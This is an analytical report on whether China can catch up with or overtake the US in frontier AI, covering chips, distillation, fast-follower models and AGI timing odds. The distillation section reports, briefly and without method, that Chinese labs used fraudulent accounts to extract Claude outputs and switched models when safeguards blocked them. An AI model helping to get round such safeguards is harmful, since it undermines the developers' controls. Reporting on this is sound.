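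The evidence on training is weaker. Huawei said its chips handled part of V4-Flash's training but did not say how much. In June, a Huawei-led team reported using 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for V4's post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run (James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training can be a tiny part of the total computation. It took 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, though developers have since begun to use much more computing power for it. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

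V5 will be a better test because DeepSeek reportedly plans to train it mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). According to an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, DeepSeek has called this its biggest gamble. The hardest part is keeping more than ten thousand chips working together when communication slows and individual chips fail. Huxiu doesn't expect the full results until 2028.

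If V5 is within about eight months of the best American models when it comes out, and was trained mostly on Huawei's Ascend chips, export controls will have lost much of their effect on DeepSeek. They would still limit how many such models China could train and run, because Huawei makes so few chips. A late or weak V5 would be harder to interpret, since the cause could be Huawei's hardware or software, or a mistake by DeepSeek.

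## Will China stay just behind the United States?

China will probably stay several months behind the United States for the next two or three years. Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4 and have usually caught up faster since, but none has taken the overall lead. Part of their speed comes from copying, which can bring a developer close to the leader but not past it.

### The fast-follower thesis

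A fast follower is a developer that stays close behind the leader by reproducing its advances at lower cost. Applied to countries, the thesis is that China's lag will stay short because copying an advance is cheaper than discovering it, but won't disappear because copying requires someone to copy. A simple model shows how this could produce a stable gap:

monthly change in the gap = US gain − China's own gain − (copying rate × gap).

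Suppose, with invented numbers, that American models gain 2 points a month, that Chinese developers' own research adds 1 point a month, and that copying closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 10 points, or five months of American progress, because copying then adds another point a month and Chinese models improve as fast as American ones. Copying adds more when the gap is wider and less when it is narrower, so the gap moves back toward 10 points if it changes. China can take the lead only if its own research adds more than 2 points a month.

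Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the most detailed version of the thesis. A developer short of compute can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods or train on the output of the leaders' models, but only the first can put it ahead. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, mainly because China will be short of chips.

Others doubt that the lag is stable. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the lag has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two to three. It expects competitors to replicate AGI, just as the Soviet Union replicated the atomic bomb, which took four years. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan said Chinese models were at least several months behind American ones, but that Chinese policymakers want AI for industry and public services rather than AGI. If Chan is right about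 their goals, they may not mind a short lag.

### Published research and staff

Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for a developer to build it. After DeepMind showed in 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 model could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a similar model, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%.

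Reasoning models spread in the same way. OpenAI didn't publish its method for o1, but several companies had their own versions within months. Epoch heard second-hand that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

Still, copying a method takes time and compute. A developer who understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing their own research.

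Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge that companies don't publish, such as which experiments failed. Fortune (2026) reports that China trains 1.5 to 2 times as many AI-relevant PhDs as the United States, and that many researchers who trained abroad are returning. But American companies pay more. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Nobody seems to have estimated how many months China gains from those who return.

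### Open-weight models and distillation

Distillation originally meant training a "student" model to match the probability that its "teacher" gave to every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term now usually means training on the teacher's written answers. Open-weight models may be easier to distil because anyone can get their full probabilities. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that strong open-weight models also reduce the need to use Claude or GPT as a teacher.

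DeepSeek has shown how well distillation can work. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 4 billion tokens of output from its own model, R1. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on a maths competition test, close to R1's 79.8%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Under the earlier formula, with effective compute growing 12-fold a year, a tenfold compute gap means a lag of about 11 months. If distillation reduced the compute needed threefold, the lag would fall to roughly six months, which is close to many of the measured lags.

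That may be too generous, because distillation can raise scores on particular tests more than general ability. Strong reasoning also requires a model to learn by trial and error, which a teacher model's answers can't fully replace. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives reasoning models a good start but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* says that losing distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than large ones with plenty of their own data.

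ByteDance offers a partial test of whether distillation helps. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Epoch guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is inefficient for its training compute, as we would expect if distillation helps. But it guesses the same about xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, so the ban may not be the reason.

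### The accusations of 2026

American companies generally forbid competitors from training on their models' outputs, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI told a House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only about 150,000.

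The numbers then grew. In a June letter to lawmakers, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five. The periods differ, so the last column converts them to daily averages:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
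|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | At least 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | At least 250,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Anthropic said its own experiments had produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up training data. Anthropic also said that Alibaba had used Claude to help develop its training systems, so Chinese developers may be using American models to help with research as well as to train their own models on the outputs.

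The US government made similar accusations in July, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

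The strongest claim came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies named six companies and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

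China's Ministry of Commerce replied in July that the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones to depend on distillation. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Anthropic later named SenseTime as one of the seven companies.

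The ministry's point about timing is weak. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer can add a new model's outputs late in training, although it can't rebuild its whole model that quickly.

The ministry has a better case on the double standard. Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, whereas Anthropic hadn't permitted this use of Claude.

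Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, and the company has an interest in how people interpret them because it supports export controls and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. Repeated accusations from several companies and agencies are good evidence that large-scale distillation happens, but they do little to show that China's progress depends on it. Brookings also considers distillation only a partial explanation for that progress.

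### Theft and falling costs

Theft can save a developer years of experiments. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). There is no good public estimate of how much such theft has shortened China's lag.

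The distillation campaigns described above extracted models' outputs, not their weights. Stealing a model's weights would reduce China's lag more suddenly. A thief with enough chips could run the model almost immediately, and the lag for that model would fall to nearly zero. The lag would return when the American developer released a better model, unless the thief had learned how to improve the stolen one.

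A follower also benefits from waiting. Amodei estimated that the cost of training an equally good model falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget one-tenth of the leader's could afford to match the leader's model after about 20 months. Chinese developers have usually needed much less time, because their budgets have grown and they have had other ways to catch up.

### How quickly has China matched American advances?

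The first four rows of this table use Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, the fifth uses METR's estimates of task length, and the last uses a blind test of developers' preferences that Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

| American advance | Date | Chinese match | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | First Chinese model to pass it | May 2024 | 14 months |
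| o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4 months |
| Full version of o1 | December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | Under 8 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | – | Over 8 months |
| Agents that complete software tasks of about an hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | February 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Over 8 months |
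| Front-end coding (Claude Fable 5) | June 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | About 1 month |

American developers built every model at the frontier of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025, which supports the claim that China doesn't pass the leader. The evidence that the lag is stable is weaker, because Chinese developers matched the first reasoning model quickly but took longer to match the next ones.

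Chinese labs have been catching up fastest in narrow skills such as front-end coding. Long-running agents are probably harder to copy because they must learn to recover from their own mistakes, which takes a lot of practice in realistic environments. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes the American lead in coding agents as large and not closing.

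Training compute gives some idea of how much copying helped. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored almost the same as the original GPT-4, released 15 months earlier, and used about a seventh of the compute. If the compute needed for a given score falls fourfold each year, it would have fallen to a little over a sixth in that time (4^1.25 = 5.7), so copying would explain little of the reduction.

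Epoch estimates that R1, by contrast, took about a tenth as much compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. The trend of falling compute requirements would explain only a 1.6-fold reduction over the four months between o1-preview and R1. DeepSeek's efficient design probably accounts for part of the remaining sixfold reduction, and knowing that OpenAI's approach worked must have spared DeepSeek some failed experiments.

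The lag between two countries can also stay constant without copying, if their compute grows at the same rate and their methods improve equally fast. Epoch suspects that the lag has changed little mainly because the compute gap has changed little.

### What could shorten the lag

Chinese developers would catch up faster if they made more original advances, and they have already made some that Americans use. DeepSeek developed latent attention and GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind R1. The Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle, switched to GRPO for a version of its Tülu 3 model in 2025. scaling01 also ranks Kimi K3 among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

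A shortage of compute can encourage this kind of work, because it gives developers more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. But testing ideas also takes compute, and most of the biggest advances came from companies that had plenty. Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI built the first reasoning model.

American companies can also copy Chinese advances, especially published ones, and use them with more chips. A Chinese developer would probably have to keep a discovery secret to gain a lasting lead from it. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed.

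### What could lengthen it

American developers are becoming more secretive. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University. American developers also withhold some models from the general public, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil either model.

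Withholding a model doesn't always keep others from matching it. By July 2026, a Z.ai model could reportedly rival Mythos at finding security bugs, though Chinese models still lagged at working autonomously, according to UnHerd (2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about three months earlier.

Companies can also make a public model's outputs less useful for training, for instance by summarising its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills because of the model's safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. Protecting outputs will therefore do little to lengthen China's lag unless all the leading companies do it.

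A growing compute gap would be harder for China to get around. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Moonshot had so little spare compute that it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Developers with more compute can run more AI agents to speed up their research, so the lag could grow even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

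### Does a short lag mean China could overtake?

A lag of a few months doesn't reveal how well a follower would do without a leader. Suppose again that American models gain 2 points a month, and compare two invented followers:

| | Copier | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Own gain per month | 0 points | 1.8 points |
| Share of the gap closed by copying each month | 20% | 2% |
| Stable gap | 10 points (5 months) | 10 points (5 months) |
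| Gap a year after copying becomes impossible | 34 points (17 months) | 12.4 points (about 6 months) |
| If American models stop improving | Never passes them | Passes them after about 5 months |

Benchmarks would show both followers five months behind, but only the researcher could lead.

China's progress probably depends partly on American models and partly on its own research. Its developers spend heavily on experiments and have invented methods that others use. But they also went to great lengths to get Claude's outputs, which suggests they found them valuable. If American companies kept their best models private for a year, the change in China's lag would be much better evidence of how fast it can advance alone.

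## What could put China ahead?

Before about 2030, China's best chance of reaching AGI first is to find a much more efficient method that American companies can't quickly copy. A government project that pooled the country's chips would bring China closer but probably not put it ahead. If AGI takes until the late 2030s, China's electricity and manufacturing could matter more, provided it can make enough advanced chips. A crisis in the United States could also help China, though most crises would take years to erase the American advantage in compute.

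### Does Beijing want AGI?

The Chinese government wants AI in wide use, but it has shown less interest in AGI. Its AI Plus policy of August 2025 promotes AI in science, industry, consumer products and public services. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, pointed out that the text never mentions AGI (Geopolitechs, *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*). The goal is to have AI in use across 90% of the economy by 2030 (VandeHei, *Inside China's mind on AI*, 2026). Officials already put the figure for key industries above 80%, though that could include companies that barely use AI (Xinhua, *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application*, 2026).

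China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan commits the government to "exploring" paths to AGI. The government's work report for 2026, published the same month, does not mention AGI. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that officials chose the cautious verb "exploring" because they doubt that building ever larger models is the only route to AGI.

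Analysts disagree about what the Chinese term for AGI means. It translates literally as "general artificial intelligence", and Chan (2026) argued in *Does China care about AGI?* that officials mostly use it for general-purpose AI rather than software for a single task. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, whose team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, told Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* that Chinese writers use it interchangeably with "AGI". The five-year plan, which came out a month after Chan wrote, lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. Qian takes this as a sign in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Beijing now means something closer to the American idea, but still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

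The strongest claim on the other side comes from Matthew Johnson in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. He argues that frontier research and wide use of AI are parts of one strategy. He has good evidence that the state funds AGI research, such as an AGI institute that Beijing's city government helped set up in 2020. His case that AGI is central to national policy is weaker because it relies on passages about AI agents and large models, which a government could promote without caring about AGI.

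Chan suggested three signs that Beijing was racing: importing as many Nvidia chips as possible, taking central control of computing power, and keeping the best models closed. The first two haven't appeared. The third is less clear. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. But the heads of Chinese laboratories said they were under no pressure to close their models, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

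Chinese companies are more open about wanting AGI. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors again in May 2026 that he was aiming for AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI to go beyond AGI and improve itself. Other companies may be working towards AGI without calling it that. Qian notes that MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

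A Chinese company could reach AGI first without any national decision to race. Beijing's intentions mainly affect how much help the company gets, and they could change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth as leaders' view of their technological position changed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi agreed with Trump in September 2026 to call the technology "super intelligence", but this is weak evidence of Beijing's thinking because Trump already preferred the term.

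### Pooling the country's chips

China's computing power is spread across many companies and local data centres. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly 1.8 million of them in China. As a hypothetical example, suppose the leading American developer has 2 million and its closest Chinese rival has 100,000. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the earlier formula gives a lag of about 14 months. If the government gave half the chips in China to one developer, it would have 900,000 and the lag would fall to about four months.

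That would be the biggest change Beijing could make before 2030, but the Chinese developer would still be behind. The real gain would also be smaller, because about half the chips in China are Chinese-made and developers can't easily combine them with Nvidia's in one training run. Moving the chips or building a site for them would probably take a year or two, during which the United States could start a similar project. Companies would also lose the chips they use to serve customers, which would undermine AI Plus.

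China's current plans are much more modest. The government is building a national network that sends computing jobs to underused data centres, and it is considering some very large clusters. The network can make better use of existing chips, but it isn't designed to concentrate them on one model. DeepSeek would be an obvious candidate to run a national project, since Graylin reports that the state now owns part of it.

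Published odds of a government project, such as the 9% from Manifold's traders, don't single out China.

### Electricity and data centres

China is building power stations much faster than the United States. VandeHei cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. According to DigiChina, China added 216 gigawatts of solar power in 2023, 278 in 2024 and 315 in 2025.

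This is far more power than Chinese AI can use. If each of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, together they need about 4 gigawatts. Solar panels produce perhaps 15% of their maximum output on average, so the panels added in 2025 alone supply about 47 gigawatts, or 11 times as much. Buildings aren't scarce either. Local governments built so many data centres without checking demand that the new plan tries to restrain them.

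Electricity could put China ahead only if Chinese factories made far more AI chips, which is unlikely before 2030. Until then, cheap power mainly makes inefficient Chinese chips cheaper to run. Subsidies have reportedly halved the electricity costs of some data centres that use them. A power shortage in the United States could matter sooner. VandeHei calls electricity the biggest bottleneck for American data centres. But a shortage would only slow the growth of America's computing power, and would not take away the chips already running.

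### Money and researchers

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a total of $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June, raised about $7.4 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes a round of nearly $16 billion, equal to about nine days of the four American companies' planned spending, with powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

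China's total spending on AI is hard to estimate fairly because so much of the money comes through state funds and banks. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (over $500 billion) by the end of 2025, but that figure covers all kinds of technology and many years of lending. Beijing could afford to spend far more on AI. Export controls would still limit how many of the best chips it could buy, so extra funding would help more once China can make its own.

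Talent is a more promising advantage for China. It already trains more AI-relevant PhDs than the United States, and far fewer AI researchers move to America than in 2017. But a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 won't finish until about 2030. If AGI arrives before then, China's advantage will depend on whether experienced researchers move there. CNBC (2026) reported that Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, said he wanted to help establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China.

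A few people like Yao could save a Chinese company months of failed experiments. But they would put China ahead only if so many came that American companies also slowed down, and those companies pay much more. China also uses its researchers less effectively for this purpose. Ben Murphy, a CSET translator, told DigiChina that far more of China's scientific breakthroughs come from state universities and institutes than from companies, which often fail to turn them into products.

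### Robots and other methods

China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Many Chinese scientists think AI must act in the physical world to become generally intelligent, so they see robots as a route to AGI as well as a product. Qian describes a loop in which a model predicts what an action will do, a robot tries the action, and the result trains the model.

The loop is far from working at scale. Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker, produced only 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025, and people still did about 80% of its assembly work by hand. Graylin thinks China's hardware advantage is durable but that its robots are held back by software and training, which need compute. This route would therefore help China mainly if AGI arrives late. Qian also suspects that the theory is popular partly because it makes China's chip shortage look less important.

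China is also funding approaches that differ more from today's language models. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's top state-funded institutes were exploring alternative routes to AGI, though large models still took up much of the country's AI investment. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that the West risks relying on a "monoculture". If language models stop improving before they reach AGI, American companies could have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the wrong kind of system, though they would still own the chips, which most other methods can also use.

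To put China ahead, a new method would have to be more than seven times as efficient as American methods, because the United States has about seven times as much compute. If it were 20 times as efficient, the formula gives China a lead of about five months. That lead would last only until American companies copied the method. Secrecy might not delay them for long, since DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months.

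A discovery like this could come at any time, so it is the only route that could put China ahead if AGI arrives early and the United States suffers no setback. It would threaten the American lead most if it came in the last few months before AGI, when American labs would have no time to copy it. The closest published estimate is Justin Lin's 20% chance that a Chinese company would lead in AI within three to five years.

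### Could wide use of AI make China first?

Jeffrey Ding, whose 2018 index put China well behind, has since made the best-known case that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread general technologies throughout their economies. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, for example, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers who could use new machinery in many industries.

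Ding's argument is about economic power, and a country could lead in that and still reach AGI second. His argument also doesn't clearly favour China, because in earlier work he found that China was much worse at spreading new technologies than at producing them. Cloud computing is a recent example. About 28% of organisations' computing in China runs in the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, according to a Chinese state think tank cited by DigiChina.

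In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan sees similar obstacles to AI Plus, including local governments short of cash and weak private investment. But he also thinks the policy gives people permission to experiment and could release useful training data.

Wide use of AI could put China first only if it brought Chinese developers enough money or data to overtake American ones. So far, Graylin reports, chatbots and other text services earn little in China, and Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on customers abroad. Even if those earnings grew, they would take years to turn into better models, so this route matters only if AGI comes late.

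### Shocks to the United States

A shock could help China by slowing the growth of American compute. If China's compute grows faster than America's, the time until the two are equal is

years = ln(US compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ ln(Chinese growth ÷ US growth),

where growth is the factor by which compute multiplies each year. This table starts from the present ratio of about seven to one. The growth rates are invented.

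| Shock | US growth | Chinese growth | Years until equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies stop buying chips | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| US investment falls sharply | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| War or blockade cuts off Taiwan's chips | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Local opposition slows data centres | 2.0 | 2.5 | 8.7 |

An investment collapse is the quickest of these. It could happen if investors decided that AI would never earn back its cost, and Brookings calls American spending a giant, risky bet on AGI. But the first two rows assume that China keeps buying chips at full speed. A worldwide crash would also hurt Chinese developers, because they too sell to foreign customers and raise money from investors, though state support might let them recover sooner.

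A war over Taiwan would threaten the supply of advanced chips, because TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors there. China would lose much of its own supply too. Graylin reports that Chinese developers still train their best models largely on Nvidia chips in other countries. Chinese factories would keep running if they could get materials and spare parts, while America would depend on plants such as TSMC's in Arizona. Chips already in data centres would keep working for years, so a blockade in 2027 would probably do little to change who reaches AGI by 2029, but it could decide who reaches it in 2035. There seems to be no published estimate of this effect.

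Residents who object to data centres over noise, water use or electricity bills can delay individual projects by months or years. Companies can usually build in another state or abroad, so opposition would have to spread widely and last most of a decade to give China the lead.

Regulation could act faster, because a law can stop a company from using chips it already has. To put China ahead, a law would have to delay American training by more than the current lead of several months, while China continued without a similar delay. Delaying only the release of new models wouldn't change who builds AGI first. Regulation is a risk mainly if AGI is close, because American companies would have time to recover if it were a decade away.

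## How does a lead today translate into the odds of being first?

A country seven months behind in AI could have a 1% chance of reaching AGI first or a 40% chance, depending on how much the gap might change before then. The United States is a strong favourite if AGI arrives within a year or two, because China would have little time to catch up, but the present lead matters less if AGI takes longer. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, seems to have begun at Anthropic and could either widen the gap or close it.

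### From months to a percentage

Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that the United States will be L months ahead when the first AGI arrives, with a standard deviation of s months. The standard deviation measures uncertainty: there is about a two-thirds chance that the true lead is within s months of the best guess. A negative lead means that China is first. If the possible leads follow a normal distribution (a bell curve),

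chance that China is first = Φ(−L ÷ s),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

With invented values of L = 7 and s = 10, China's chance is Φ(−0.7), or 24%. If s is 5, the chance falls to 8%, so two people who agree on the lead can still disagree about the odds by a factor of three. If the lead is 3 months and s is 10, the chance rises to 38%.

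We can also use the formula to estimate s from a forecast. Manifold's traders gave China at most about a 20% chance in November 2025. If they expected a seven-month US lead, 20% implies an s of about 8 months.

It is hard to choose s. China's lag on Epoch AI's index averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14, which suggests an s of perhaps 3 months and a 1% chance for China. That estimate is too confident because the record covers only a few years, none of which included a war over Taiwan or a Chinese discovery that American companies couldn't copy. Measurements of the present lag also differ by several months.

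The bell curve may be wrong, because a country that only copies the leader can never reduce its lag below zero and move ahead. If a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that China depends too much on copying to take the lead, the 24% becomes 12%.

### Why the date of AGI matters

A later date gives the lead more time to change. If it changes randomly each year with a standard deviation of 5 months, and one year's change doesn't affect the next, then

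s = 5 × √(years until AGI).

The square root appears because good and bad years partly cancel out. This table counts from the end of 2026 and starts with a seven-month lead. All its inputs are invented:

| AGI arrives at the end of | s | China's odds if L stays at 7 | If L shrinks by half a month a year | If L grows by half a month a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 months | 8% | 10% | 7% |
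| 2030 | 10 months | 24% | 31% | 18% |
| 2035 | 15 months | 32% | 43% | 22% |
| 2050 | 24 months | 39% | 58% | 22% |

If the average US lead stays the same, a later AGI date always raises China's odds, but never above 50%. China becomes the favourite only if the average lead falls below zero, for example because its factories learn to make enough advanced chips. If the lead grows, a later date eventually stops helping China. The table may also overstate China's odds in the later rows, because copying tends to pull the gap back to its usual size, which keeps s from growing indefinitely.

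Some disagreements about China are therefore disagreements about when AGI will arrive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The LEAP expert panel's median date for its version of AGI was 2050. If both groups expected the same steady seven-month lead, Lifland and colleagues' forecast would be near the top of the table and the panel's at the bottom.

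A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive should average the rows. If 2027, 2030 and 2035 are equally likely and the lead holds steady, China has about a 21% chance of being first.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

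METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

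The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about what it showed.

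The change appears even sharper in OpenAI's data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

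A pretraining loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that models improve seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

The sudden drop may not come from automated research either. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the drop is partly a one-off. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since suggested that differences in how well models use long outputs also help explain why the loss broke from its trend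 while capability indexes did not.

How easily Chinese developers can share in a speed-up in AI progress depends on its cause. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI capabilities accelerated* linked a speed-up in three of its four measures to the arrival of reasoning models. DeepSeek reproduced the first of those models in four months, so Chinese developers soon shared in that speed-up. A speed-up from using a powerful private model for research would be harder to share in.

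### What a speed-up does to the lead

If American progress becomes four times faster, a six-month lead equals 24 months of progress at the old pace. Whether China falls 24 months behind depends on when its own research speeds up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American models score 100, Chinese models score 88, and both gain 2 points a month, so China is six months behind. American models then start gaining 8 points a month, and AGI takes 148 points:

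| When Chinese progress also becomes four times faster | US reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | In 6 months | In 7.5 months | 1.5 months |
| When Chinese models score 100 | In 6 months | In 12 months | 6 months |
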